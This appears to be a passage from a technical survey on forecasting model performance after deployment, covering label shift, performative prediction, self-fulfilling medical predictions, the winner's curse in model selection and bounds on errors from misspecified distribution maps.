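| Criterion | Three models: pairs in the right order | Eight models: pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast accuracy | 3 of 3 | 27 of 28 |
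| Held-out accuracy | 1 of 3 | 24 of 28 |
| Smallest predicted drop | 2 of 3 | 21 of 28 |

The forecast ranks only one pair of models wrongly, so its order matches the true one except that two neighbours are swapped. Only eight of the 40,320 possible orders of eight models have at most one pair wrong, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The forecast's average error here is 3.6 points, against 9.5 for the held-out score.

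But the held-out score also ranks these eight models well. It orders 24 pairs correctly, which a random order would match or beat less than one time in a hundred. The forecast orders three more pairs correctly than the held-out score, although the held-out scores were too high by much more than in the three-model test. This pattern is expected if most of the drop is common to all candidates. The three-model test, in which the held-out score ordered one pair of three correctly, makes standard validation look worse than it is.

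Both versions share the same favourable conditions. The simulation draws classes in new proportions, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that label shift always holds when data are reweighted by class, because the examples within each class stay the same. The class accuracies therefore carry over, apart from sampling noise, and, as in the adapter tests, they are the right input for T by construction. All eight models were tested under the same simulated rule, so their results cover only one setting.

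No one appears to have published a replication of the selection test, on simulated or real deployments. Kirev and colleagues later simulated induced shift too, but they trained a new model to suit the shift instead of choosing among finished ones.

### A related test with outside shift

Volpi and colleagues come closest to providing an independent check. They select models by predicted accuracy under label shift that has an external cause. In their motivating example, a hospital has trained several diagnostic classifiers on records from before an epidemic. The disease suddenly becomes much more common, and patients arrive in batches whose true diagnoses are not yet known. For each batch, the method predicts every classifier's accuracy and uses the classifier with the highest prediction.

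The accuracy prediction step comes from *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo Fernandez and Sebastiani, 2025). Because each class keeps its error rates under label shift, the method can set up a system of linear equations for the table of true against assigned classes. Solving the system requires the class shares in the new batch, which the method estimates from the unlabelled examples. *LEAP* reports that its predictions tend to be more accurate than those of earlier methods when it uses the best available technique for estimating those shares. This agrees with the formula above, in which the shares are the only unknown.

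The experiment used logistic regression, nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks, each trained with many settings. For each data set, the researchers drew 1,000 batches of 100 examples, with class shares chosen at random from all possible combinations. Choosing models by predicted accuracy gave an average accuracy of 77.1% over 29 data sets, compared with 74.5% for standard validation.

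Choosing by predicted accuracy did better than standard validation on 15 data sets, worse on 12, and equally well on two. Most of the losses were under two points, but it scored 34.9% against 42.3% on *wine-quality* and 74.3% against 80.6% on *phishing*. More than a third of the total gain comes from a single two-class data set, *german*, where the model chosen by standard validation scored 49.6% and the one chosen by predicted accuracy scored 76.9%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50% on such batches, with the same wide scatter that Volpi and colleagues report for the model standard validation chose. Standard validation had probably picked a model that nearly always predicted the more common class, which is sensible on the old data but useless when the class shares can be anything. The two-class formula flags such a model because its accuracies on the two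 classes are about as far apart as they can be.

The benefit also grew with the size of the shift. When the class shares had hardly changed, most methods performed about equally well, and standard validation came close to an oracle that always picks the best classifier for the batch. Under large shifts, standard validation did much worse than the oracle, while choosing by predicted accuracy still came close to it.

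These results support the second half of the forecasting procedure, which ranks the candidates using class shares and class accuracies. They provide little evidence about the first half, forecasting the shares, because Volpi and colleagues estimate the shares from a batch that has already arrived and is the same for every candidate. Under induced shift, the developer has to forecast the shares separately for each candidate, before any such data exist. The method can also switch classifiers from batch to batch, so a bad choice affects only one batch, whereas a bad choice lasts longer for a developer who deploys a single model.

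### Choosing by level or by drop

A forecast gives the developer two numbers for each candidate, its predicted accuracy and the predicted drop from its held-out score. The drop measures how brittle a candidate is but leaves out how accurate it was to begin with, so the candidate with the smallest drop may not be the best choice. For example, a classifier that tosses a coin between two classes has an accuracy of 50% on each, so label shift cannot lower its score. Choosing by smallest drop would favour it over any model that is less accurate on one class than the other if that weaker class becomes more common.

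The CIFAR-100 results show the same problem in a milder form. Among the three models, model 3 has the smallest predicted drop, at 4.27 points against 4.46 for model 2. A developer who chose by predicted drop would have deployed model 3 and ended 2.82 points below the best candidate. The predicted drops are also in the wrong order, since model 2 lost less than model 3. Among the eight models, ranking by predicted drop got 21 pairs right, three fewer than the held-out ranking. Ranking by drop ignores the held-out scores, and this lost more correct pairs than the drop forecasts added.

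Evidence on outside shift supports the same conclusion. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared many models on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a shift between the training data and the later test data. Methods designed for robustness reduced the drop in accuracy after the shift, but they also lowered accuracy on the original data. A developer who looked only at the drop would count that as progress even where accuracy after the shift was no better. They also found a linear trend between accuracy before and after the shift, so in these tasks the held-out score helped predict later performance. The size of the drop was strongly related to the change in class shares, which suggests that forecasts of class shares are useful even where the shift is not purely a label shift.

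The selection rule is therefore to choose the candidate with the highest predicted level. The drop is still worth reporting too, because it shows how much the predicted level depends on the forecast of the shift. Suppose two candidates both have a forecast of 83%, one down from 84% and the other from 95%. The first will be close to 83% almost regardless of how the data shift. The second will be much better than 83% if people react less than T predicts and much worse if they react more, so deploying it relies on the forecast shift being, if anything, too large.

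A single drop in accuracy also applies to only one assumed strength of shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under visual changes, such as a gradual transition to a cartoon style, and found that the ranking of models by their drop in accuracy varied with both the kind of change and its strength. In the two-class example, A is the better choice at τ = −5 and B at τ = −1. The developer should therefore compute the level and the drop for several plausible strengths of response and check whether the same candidate ranks first each time.

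*CNS-Bench* also handles close results sensibly, giving two models the same rank if their accuracy estimates, plus or minus one standard error, overlap. By that standard, models 2 and 3 in the CIFAR-100 test tie on predicted accuracy, and the developer could choose between them based on cost, speed or fairness.

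## When predictions change the outcomes themselves

Under label shift, a candidate keeps its accuracy on each class, so the developer only has to forecast the class shares. This no longer works when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as when a lender sets interest rates by predicted risk or a doctor chooses a treatment by predicted survival. A candidate that was right about a patient in the held-out data may then be wrong about an identical patient after deployment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang list other cases in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. Zillow's estimates of house prices affect what the houses sell for, and pupils tend to do better when their teachers expect more of them.

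### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues hold the features X fixed and assume that a model affects each person's outcome Y only through the prediction Ŷ that the person received. The shift statistic is then the list of the model's predictions. The developer needs to learn the outcome model

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which gives the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The notation do(·) marks a deliberate intervention, as opposed to a prediction that these people happened to receive.

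M is the same whichever model is in service. To forecast how a candidate f will perform, the developer computes its prediction f(x) for each held-out person and plugs it into M. Suppose a borrower has a 20% chance of default at the ordinary interest rate and a 35% chance at the higher rate that follows a prediction of default. A candidate that predicts repayment will be wrong about this borrower 20% of the time, and one that predicts default will be wrong 65% of the time. Records from borrowers who paid the ordinary rate would put the second figure at 80%. Averaging these error rates over all held-out people gives the candidate's forecast error. (For a continuous outcome, the squared error also depends on how widely outcomes scatter around M, so the developer would model the loss itself in the same way.)

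The developer can learn M from logs that record each person's features, the prediction they received and the outcome. A second model, the meta-model, learns to predict the outcome from the features and the prediction, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call predicting from predictions. Kirev and colleagues' corrected risk requires the developer to know the size of the effect beforehand, whereas here the developer may be able to estimate it from the logs. This is possible only if the deployer stored the predictions, and public benchmark data sets rarely include them.

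### The cost of leaving the prediction out

Suppose the developer ignores the logged predictions and learns the outcome from the features alone. Let the true relation be Y = g(X) + αŶ + noise, where α is the strength of the effect, and let f₀ be the model in service when the data were collected. The best predictor the developer can learn is then h(x) = g(x) + αf₀(x). If another model f₁ goes into service, the average outcome becomes g(x) + αf₁(x), and h is off by α(f₁(x) − f₀(x)). Under squared error, the extra loss is therefore

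α² × E[(f₁(X) − f₀(X))²].

With α = 0.5 and a mean squared gap of 0.04, meaning the predictions typically differ by 0.2, the extra loss is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Collecting more data under f₀ doesn't reduce this loss. For other loss functions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the extra loss is between μ/2 and γ/2 times the same expression, where μ and γ bound the loss function's curvature. For squared error both constants equal 2, so the bounds coincide.

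If the developer deploys h, then f₁ = h, and the extra loss disappears only if h gives everyone the same prediction as f₀. In that case, f₀ was already performatively stable.

The formula assumes that the noise has the same spread whatever the prediction, but yes-or-no outcomes are most uncertain when their probability is one half. In the earlier example from Perdomo and colleagues, the candidate with θ = 0.20 has an effect strength of 0.2 and a mean squared gap of 0.04 from the uninformative score in use, so the formula gives an extra loss of 0.0016. Yet the candidate's risk fell by 0.016, because its predictions also made the outcomes less uncertain. The degradation therefore includes the change in the outcomes' uncertainty as well as the extra loss.

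### Why one model's logs are not enough

Most deployed models are deterministic, meaning they always give the same prediction for the same features. The logs then contain only one prediction for each x, namely f₀(x). The function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f₀(x)), which ignores its second input, fits these logs exactly as well as M does. But it implies that predictions have no effect, so it forecasts the same outcomes for every candidate. More records from the same model can't show which function is right. M is not identifiable, because more than one function agrees with the data.

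Suppose the true relation between an outcome y, a single feature x and the prediction ŷ is y = x + 0.5ŷ. If the deployed model predicts ŷ = 2x, every logged outcome equals 2x (ignoring noise). At least three relations fit these logs, and they give different forecasts for a candidate that predicts 3x.

| Fitted relation | Outcome under the deployed model | Forecast for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
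| y = 2x | 2x | 2x |
| y = x + 0.5ŷ | 2x | 2.5x |
| y = ŷ | 2x | 3x |

### When the logs do identify the effect

**Randomised predictions.** If the deployed model adds random noise to its output, people with the same features receive different predictions, and differences in their outcomes show how the prediction affects the outcome. M can then be identified from the logs for any candidate that has output overlap with the deployed model, meaning that the deployed model had some chance of predicting whatever the candidate would predict for each person. Noise of up to 0.05 in either direction covers a candidate whose scores differ from the deployed model's by 0.03, but not one whose scores differ by 0.2. Some deployers already add noise of unlimited range to protect privacy, which covers every candidate in principle, although the logs will contain few examples of large departures. In lending,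 random scores would mean random interest rates, which regulation currently prevents, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note.

A developer can also randomise before training any model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss and testing whether the two groups have different outcomes. If the outcome occurs at rate p₀ in one group and p₁ in the other, and s = p₀ + p₁, the number of cases needed per group at the 5% significance level is

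N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2(p₀ − p₁)²).

A true difference between rates of 20% and 30% just reaches significance with about 144 cases per group, while a difference between 20% and 22% needs about 3,190. At these sizes the test would detect the difference only about half the time, and the conventional 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many cases. The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. If a prediction helps some people and harms others, the effects can cancel out and the test may find nothing.

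**A deployed model more complex than the true relation.** Deterministic predictions can be enough if the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. In the example above, suppose the deployed model predicts ŷ = 2x + x² instead of 2x. The logged outcomes are then

x + 0.5(2x + x²) = 2x + 0.5x².

If the analyst knows that the direct effect of x is linear, the relation must have the form ax + bŷ, which equals (a + 2b)x + bx² on these logs. The squared term can only come from the prediction, so matching the x² terms gives the strength of the prediction's effect, b = 0.5. Matching the x terms then gives a = 1. With the linear model ŷ = 2x, there is no squared term, so any a and b with a + 2b = 2 fit.

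We can't confirm from the logs that the direct effect is linear. If x² could also affect the outcome directly, y = 2x + 0.5x² with no effect of predictions would fit just as well. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect the condition to hold often, since modern models tend to have far more parameters than they need. But a large network trained to fit the outcome closely may closely approximate the true relation, in which case its extra parameters provide little information about the effect of predictions.

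When predictions take only a few values, their effect on outcomes can be separated from that of people's features, because the prediction jumps at a cut-off while the features change gradually. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a dropout warning system, used in Wisconsin from 2012 to 2023, that labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Pupils just on either side of a cut-off are almost alike but receive different labels. Suppose 78% of pupils just inside the high-risk category graduate, compared with 74% of those just outside it. The label would then have raised graduation by four points near the cut-off, presumably because schools gave these pupils extra help.

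To apply the four points to everyone, the analyst has to assume that the effects are separable, meaning that the outcome is the sum of one term that depends on the features and another that depends on the prediction. Without this assumption, the comparison holds only near the cut-off. The Wisconsin system also gave schools a continuous score, the estimated probability of graduating on time. If teachers responded to the score as well, the jump at the cut-off would measure only part of the effect.

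### The Census experiments

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US Census income records from California. They kept the real features but simulated each outcome as the sum of a linear function of the features, α times the prediction, and noise. One model generated the predictions in the training logs. A second model, trained on shuffled labels to make it very different from the first, generated the predictions in the test data. They then compared meta-models that received the logged prediction as an input with meta-models that did not.

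In the first experiment, the deployed model was linear and deterministic, so the effect was not identifiable, and adding the prediction as an input made the forecasts worse. The deployed model's predictions were close to the linear function that generated the outcomes, so every logged outcome was roughly (1 + α)Ŷ, and the meta-model learned this relation. It attributed the influence of the features to the prediction, so its forecasts changed far too much when the second model issued different predictions. The extra squared error equals the mean squared gap between the two models' predictions, however weak the true effect. Without the prediction as an input, the extra error is only α² times that gap. With α = 0.5 and a mean squared gap of 0.04, the extra error is 0.04 with the prediction and 0.01 without it.

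The researchers then changed the deployed model in three separate ways: they added random noise to its predictions, gave it squares and products of the features as inputs, or rounded its output to four values. In each case, the meta-model that took the prediction as an input forecast outcomes about as well as a model trained directly on data from the new deployment. With about 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough. In a version with neural networks, the prediction became a useful input once the deployed network had more than three hidden units, the number in the network that generated the direct effect.

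These tests succeeded when the conditions held and the meta-model had the right form, but in practice nobody would know that form. In another test, with binary predictions, the researchers deliberately gave the meta-model the wrong form. The logged predictions still helped on three data sets, except when the effect was very weak, and the meta-model remained accurate until the new model's predictions were almost unrelated to the deployed model's.

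With 5,000 training records, the average error and its variability both grew with the new model's distance from the deployed one. The researchers therefore advise developers to update in small steps and stay within a "trust region" around the deployed model. A developer can measure each candidate's distance from the deployed model without any outcomes, using only the features and the two models' predictions. If a distant candidate has the best predicted performance, its lead may come from the assumptions used to extrapolate, so the developer should require a larger lead before deploying it.

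The outcome model also leaves out the effect of one person's prediction on other people. Suppose a student's result rises by 0.3 for each unit of their own prediction and by 0.1 for each unit of their friends' average prediction. If friends have similar features, a full deployment gives them similar predictions, and the effect estimated from the logs is 0.4, which is the right figure for forecasting another full deployment. An experiment that changes one student's prediction at a time would give an estimate of only 0.3. Randomising individuals' predictions is the most reliable way to identify a direct effect, but it can therefore underestimate the effect of replacing the old model for everyone.

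### When a fall in accuracy is good news

The aim so far has been to forecast each candidate's accuracy after deployment, but that accuracy can be a poor guide to which candidate is best when people act on the predictions. A prediction is self-defeating if the response to it prevents the predicted outcome, as when a warning leads to successful treatment, and self-fulfilling if the response makes that outcome more likely.

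*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth and then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

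Suppose the hospital has 50 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The model predicts that the first group will survive and the second will die. Before deployment, it is right about 30 patients in each group, so its accuracy is 60%. After deployment, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy, and ten more of them die. The model is then right about 40 patients in that group, and its accuracy rises to 70%.

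The reverse can happen with a warning system. Suppose 60% of 50 high-risk patients and 20% of 50 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and a preventive drug halves the risk in the high-risk group. The table compares the two cases and includes the AUC, which measures how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For a model with only two distinct scores, the AUC is the average of its accuracy among patients who have the outcome and its accuracy among those who don't.

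| | Radiotherapy withheld from predicted non-survivors | Drug given to predicted heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 60% → 70% | 70% → 55% |
| AUC before and after | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.57 |
| Deaths or heart attacks per 100 patients | 50 → 60 | 40 → 25 |

A perfect forecast of accuracy after deployment would lead to the wrong choice here. Someone relying on it would choose the radiotherapy model over a rival with a steady accuracy of 65% that left everyone's treatment unchanged, and ten more patients would die. In the second case, the forecast would show 15 prevented heart attacks as a 15-point drop in accuracy.

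Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They consider a model that uses one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Using the model changes the treatment of only one group, and the AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart. If the hospital treated everyone before and now treats only patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUC means the untreated patients got worse. If it treated no one before, the same rise means the newly treated patients got better. Someone who monitors only the AUC can't distinguish these cases. In their simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

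Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, has a similar problem. In the same simple setting, the researchers prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changes no one's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. Such a model is useless for deciding treatment. The direction of a calibration error is more informative, because it can show whether the new policy helped or harmed patients. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive after deployment, so the new policy harmed them if nothing else has changed.

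These proofs don't cover continuous features or hospitals whose earlier treatment varied from patient to patient. The researchers recommend the AUC rule only for judging past deployments, not for evaluating new models. But the conflict between accuracy and benefit can also arise outside this simple setting, whenever a prediction decides who receives an effective treatment.

A self-fulfilling policy can also remove the evidence against it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO improves enough to help some of these patients, the hospital's records won't show the benefit, because none of them receive the treatment. This is another case of the identification problem, since the model is deterministic and the logs contain no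 similar patients who received a different decision.

### Forecasting outcomes instead of accuracy

If a model is meant to improve outcomes, the developer can forecast those outcomes directly. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) defines the deployment effect of a decision aid as the average outcome with the aid in use minus the average outcome without it. The retraining effect is the corresponding difference between a new version and the current one. Estimating either effect from features and outcomes recorded under only one system requires further assumptions.

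One solution is to measure the variable through which the prediction affects the outcome, which is usually the treatment. Before deployment, a doctor sees the candidate model's prediction and records the treatment they would choose. A second doctor, who hasn't seen the prediction, decides the actual treatment. The developer uses existing records to estimate how outcomes depend on features and treatment, then uses this relation to estimate the outcomes under the treatments the first doctor recorded.

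For example, suppose 20% of treated and 50% of untreated high-risk patients have a bad outcome, and doctors currently treat 30% of these patients. The current rate of bad outcomes is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%. If doctors who see the candidate's predictions would treat 80%, the forecast rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%, a deployment effect of −15 points. The same calculation for each candidate gives a forecast rate by which to rank them.

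The same approach works in reverse after deployment. The doctor records an intended treatment before seeing the prediction, then sees it and makes the final decision. The recorded intentions show what doctors would do without the aid, so the hospital can estimate whether the aid is helping while keeping it in use.

The method works only under two conditions. First, the prediction must affect the outcome only through treatment, and the records must include whatever else influences both treatment and outcome. If doctors tend to treat patients who look sicker, and the records don't show how sick they looked, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. Second, the records must include similar patients who received each treatment that doctors might choose when using the candidate model. The radiotherapy hospital had treated everyone, so its records could not have shown what happens without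 treatment.

Boeken and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated alarm that prompts an action whenever the predicted risk exceeds one half. Deploying the alarm cuts the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to 3%, and the estimated deployment effect is −0.47. When the developer retrains the model on the new data, it predicts low risk for high-risk people, because the alarm has been protecting them. The alarm then stops flagging them, and the bad outcomes return. The estimated effect of deploying the retrained model is +0.47, so a developer using the method would not deploy it. However, the example as specified breaks the second condition. Nobody receives the action before deployment and everyone above the threshold receives it afterwards, so both estimates rely on the fitted regression to extrapolate.

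For an alarm of this kind, the researchers recommend predicting the risk each person would face without the aid. They prove that this baseline prediction achieves the lowest possible risk with the fewest interventions if the action reduces risk to a known level and people act whenever the prediction exceeds that level. Such a predictor will look inaccurate after deployment if it works, so the developer should compare its predictions with estimated outcomes without the aid, not with the outcomes that occur.

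Patients may also not receive the treatment their clinician intended. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate three steps: whether the clinician takes the recommendation into account, what the clinician decides, and whether the patient receives that treatment. In the example above, if only 90% of intended treatments took place, 72% of patients would be treated instead of 80%, and the forecast rate of bad outcomes would rise from 26% to 28.4%. The overall percentage may not be enough to forecast outcomes, because they also depend on which patients miss treatment.

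The same distinction matters for predicting from predictions. A log may show that a score appeared on a screen, but not whether the clinician read it. Even if the treatment matches the recommendation, the clinician may have chosen it independently. An outcome model trained on such logs estimates the effect of displaying a score given clinicians' current habits. If clinicians trust a new candidate more than the old model, they will follow it more often, and the forecast will be wrong even if the outcome model estimated the old effect correctly.

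## How accurate a forecast must be to choose correctly

The CIFAR-100 forecasts were off by 2.2 points on average and still ranked all three models correctly. A rough forecast can lead to the right choice if its errors are similar for all candidates, or small compared with the true gaps between them.

### The ranking condition

Write F(A) for candidate A's forecast risk and e(A) = F(A) − PR(A) for the error of that forecast. Suppose A is truly better than B, so PR(A) < PR(B). The developer picks A if F(A) < F(B). Substituting PR + e for F and rearranging gives

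PR(B) − PR(A) > e(A) − e(B).

The developer chooses correctly whenever the true gap is larger than the difference between the two forecast errors. On CIFAR-100, the forecast was 3.9 points too optimistic for model 1 and 1.1 points too pessimistic for model 2, a difference of 5.0 points. The true gap was 6.2 points, so the developer would still choose the better model.

Errors shared by both forecasts cancel when the candidates are compared, so wrong choices come from errors that differ between candidates, for example when a shift predictor has to extrapolate for only one of them. Suppose each forecast has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three points, and the candidates' true performance differs by two points. If the two errors are unrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the developer picks the better candidate 68% of the time. If the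 errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.3 points, and the developer picks correctly 93% of the time.

When a developer scores two candidates on the same held-out examples, the candidates share part of their sampling error, and only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance of the measured difference as (q − Δ²)/n, where q is the fraction of such examples, Δ is the true difference in accuracy and n is the number of examples. Suppose two models are each about 85% accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 6% of 1,000 examples. The standard error of their difference is 0.8 points, compared with 1.6 points if they were scored on separate sets of 1,000 examples.

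A signal can predict degradation and still be a poor guide to the best candidate. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 48 neural networks on chemistry and biology tasks and computed a score from each network's internal activations. On the molecular tasks, networks with higher scores tended to have larger gaps between training loss and loss after deployment. But a network with a small gap can still perform worse after deployment than one with a larger gap, just as a candidate with a small predicted drop can. On one protein task, choosing by the score gave a lower squared error than standard validation in all 20 repetitions, but it did so by choosing networks that typically had 99.8% of their units inactive and predicted almost the same value for every protein.

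### Why the winner's forecast is too optimistic

The candidate with the best forecast is more likely than the others to have an error in its favor, so its forecast tends to be too optimistic. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If four candidates are equally good and their forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the four forecasts is on average 2.1 points too high. With 16 candidates, it is 3.5 points too high.

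When the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of true performance across candidates, and σ the standard deviation of the part of the forecast error that is specific to each candidate. In Hu and Tang's model, the winner's forecast is too high by an average of

κσ² / √(s² + σ²),

where κ is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. With four candidates and σ = 2 points, the overstatement is 1.5 points if s = 2 and 0.9 if s = 4. Close contests therefore produce the most inflated winners.

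Under the same model, the developer can correct the forecasts by multiplying each candidate's lead over the average forecast by s²/(s² + σ²). If s = σ, the winner's forecast is 80% and the average forecast is 76%, the developer should expect 78%. Hu and Tang tested the correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that scores best. With 16 test items, the winners' average measured advantage differed by 5.0 points from their advantage on held-out data, and the correction reduced the difference to 0.6 points. If all forecasts are equally uncertain, the correction lowers the winner's forecast without changing the order. However, a leading candidate whose forecast is much less certain than the others loses more of its lead and can drop to second place.

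A developer can still choose the best model when forecasts are inflated. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, notes that regret, the performance lost by not choosing the best option, depends only on which option the experimenter selects, not on the estimate of its performance. Inflation matters when the developer compares the forecast with a fixed target or with the known performance of the model already in service.

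Scoring the winner on fresh data removes the optimism that comes from sampling noise, but not the error from misspecification, which remains even with unlimited data because the assumed form of the shift is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an artificial example in which the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data gets a slope of 99.5. The line's typical error across all doses is only about 6, but its highest prediction is 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the actual benefit is 0. A second line fitted to separate data has the same slope, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

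Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A common evaluation method, which fills in unobserved outcomes from a fitted model, gave an estimated gain of about 60%. Published estimates of the gains in real refugee programmes, which range from 22% to 75%, relied on the same kind of evaluation. One of the research teams has since established gains with a method that needs no outcome model.

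### What a wrong map can cost

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) bounds the loss from using a fitted distribution map to choose a model. The developer deploys a variety of models, records the data that follow each one, and fits a map from an assumed family, such as all linear shifts. The developer then chooses the model with the lowest risk under the fitted map.

Let F(θ) be the risk of model θ under the fitted map, and F*(θ) its risk under the map that the same fitting method would produce with unlimited data. The misspecification error M is the largest difference between F* and the true risk PR over all candidates, and the statistical error S is the largest difference between F and F*. Then

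PR(chosen) − PR(best) ≤ 2(M + S).

The proof takes one line. For every candidate, F and PR differ by at most M + S, so

PR(chosen) ≤ F(chosen) + M + S ≤ F(best) + M + S ≤ PR(best) + 2(M + S).

The middle step holds because the chosen model has the lowest forecast risk. The same factor of two appears in the ranking condition, because two errors of at most M + S each can differ by at most 2(M + S).

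More data reduces only S. For well-behaved fitting problems, Lin and Zrnic show that S shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as many observations halve it. M stays the same until the developer chooses a better family of maps. An imperfect family can still be worth using, because methods that assume no form for the map improve very slowly with more data. The error bound that Lin and Zrnic cite for one such method shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)) for a model with d parameters. With ten parameters, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

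M depends on the worst error among the candidates, even if the average fit is good. In the dose example, M is 99.5. It can be much smaller, for example when the map describes 95% of the population correctly and the other 5% act arbitrarily. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, M is then at most 0.05, and with plentiful data the chosen model's loss is at most 0.10 above the best candidate's. But this guarantee is little help in choosing between candidates whose losses differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

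Lin and Zrnic tested the method in simulations, repeating each ten times. In the first, the data shifted with a model's 5 or 10 parameters, and the fitted map was always linear. When the true shift was also linear, the excess risk, which is how much the loss exceeds the best model's, fell rapidly towards zero. When they added a quadratic term to the true shift, the excess risk levelled off above zero.

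In the second simulation, 5,000 people with five features each adjusted those features to get a better score. The fitted map assumed that the effort an adjustment takes grows with the square of its size. The excess risk approached zero when this assumption held and levelled off above zero when the true exponent was 2.5 or 3 instead of 2. Retraining that ignored the shift settled quickly on a suboptimal model, and a search method that assumed no form for the map improved slowly. The pattern was similar on credit records with 17 features, 11 of which people could change, but the fitted map's accuracy advantage over retraining was smaller. The responses to the model were simulated here too, so the experiments don't show how large M is for real populations.

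### A biased coin

An example from Lin and Zrnic shows how a wrong map can still support a nearly right choice. A model predicts a coin flip with a number θ between 0 and 1, and the prediction itself changes the coin. Let the true chance of heads be

0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ².

The developer assumes the simpler form 0.5 + βθ and estimates β by least squares from flips made under values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275. (The factor 0.75 is the average of θ³ divided by the average of θ².)

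If p is the chance of heads, the expected squared error is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ². Substituting the fitted and the true p gives

forecast risk = 0.5 − 0.725θ + 0.45θ²,

true risk = 0.5 − 0.8θ + 0.7θ² − 0.2θ³.

The forecast risk is lowest at θ = 0.725/0.9 ≈ 0.806, while the true risk keeps falling until θ = 1. The table also includes the prediction a developer would choose by validating on a fair coin, as if predictions had no effect.

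| Prediction θ | How the developer arrives at it | Forecast risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | standard validation on a fair coin | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.806 | fitted linear map | 0.208 | 0.205 |
| 1.000 | true map | 0.225 | 0.200 |

Choosing by the wrong map gives the developer a model whose true risk is about 0.005 higher than the best candidate's. The forecast and true risks differ most at θ = 1, by 0.025, so the bound with unlimited data is 0.05, almost ten times the actual difference. The choice still achieves about nine tenths of the possible improvement over standard validation, even though the wrong map ranks θ = 1 second. The forecast for the chosen model is slightly pessimistic here, so such forecasts aren't always too optimistic.

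With limited data, the statistical error S in this example equals the error in the fitted slope. After 100 flips it is typically about 0.08, three times the misspecification error. After 10,000 flips it is about 0.008, and misspecification is the larger problem. More flips narrow the uncertainty around 0.806, not around 1. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals for models chosen this way, and they have the same limitation. The intervals are centred on the best model under the assumed family, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the family is right.

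### Ruling out candidates without deploying them

A developer who can't name a plausible family of maps may still be willing to assume that similar models lead to similar data. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses this assumption to bound the risk of undeployed models.

Let DPR(φ, θ) be the risk of model θ on the data that arise when model φ is in service. If φ is the current model, this is what standard validation estimates for each candidate θ. The performative confidence bounds are

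DPR(φ, θ) − Lε‖φ − θ‖ ≤ PR(θ) ≤ DPR(φ, θ) + Lε‖φ − θ‖,

where ‖φ − θ‖ is the distance between the two models' parameters. With several deployed models, the developer uses the highest of the lower bounds and the lowest of the upper bounds.

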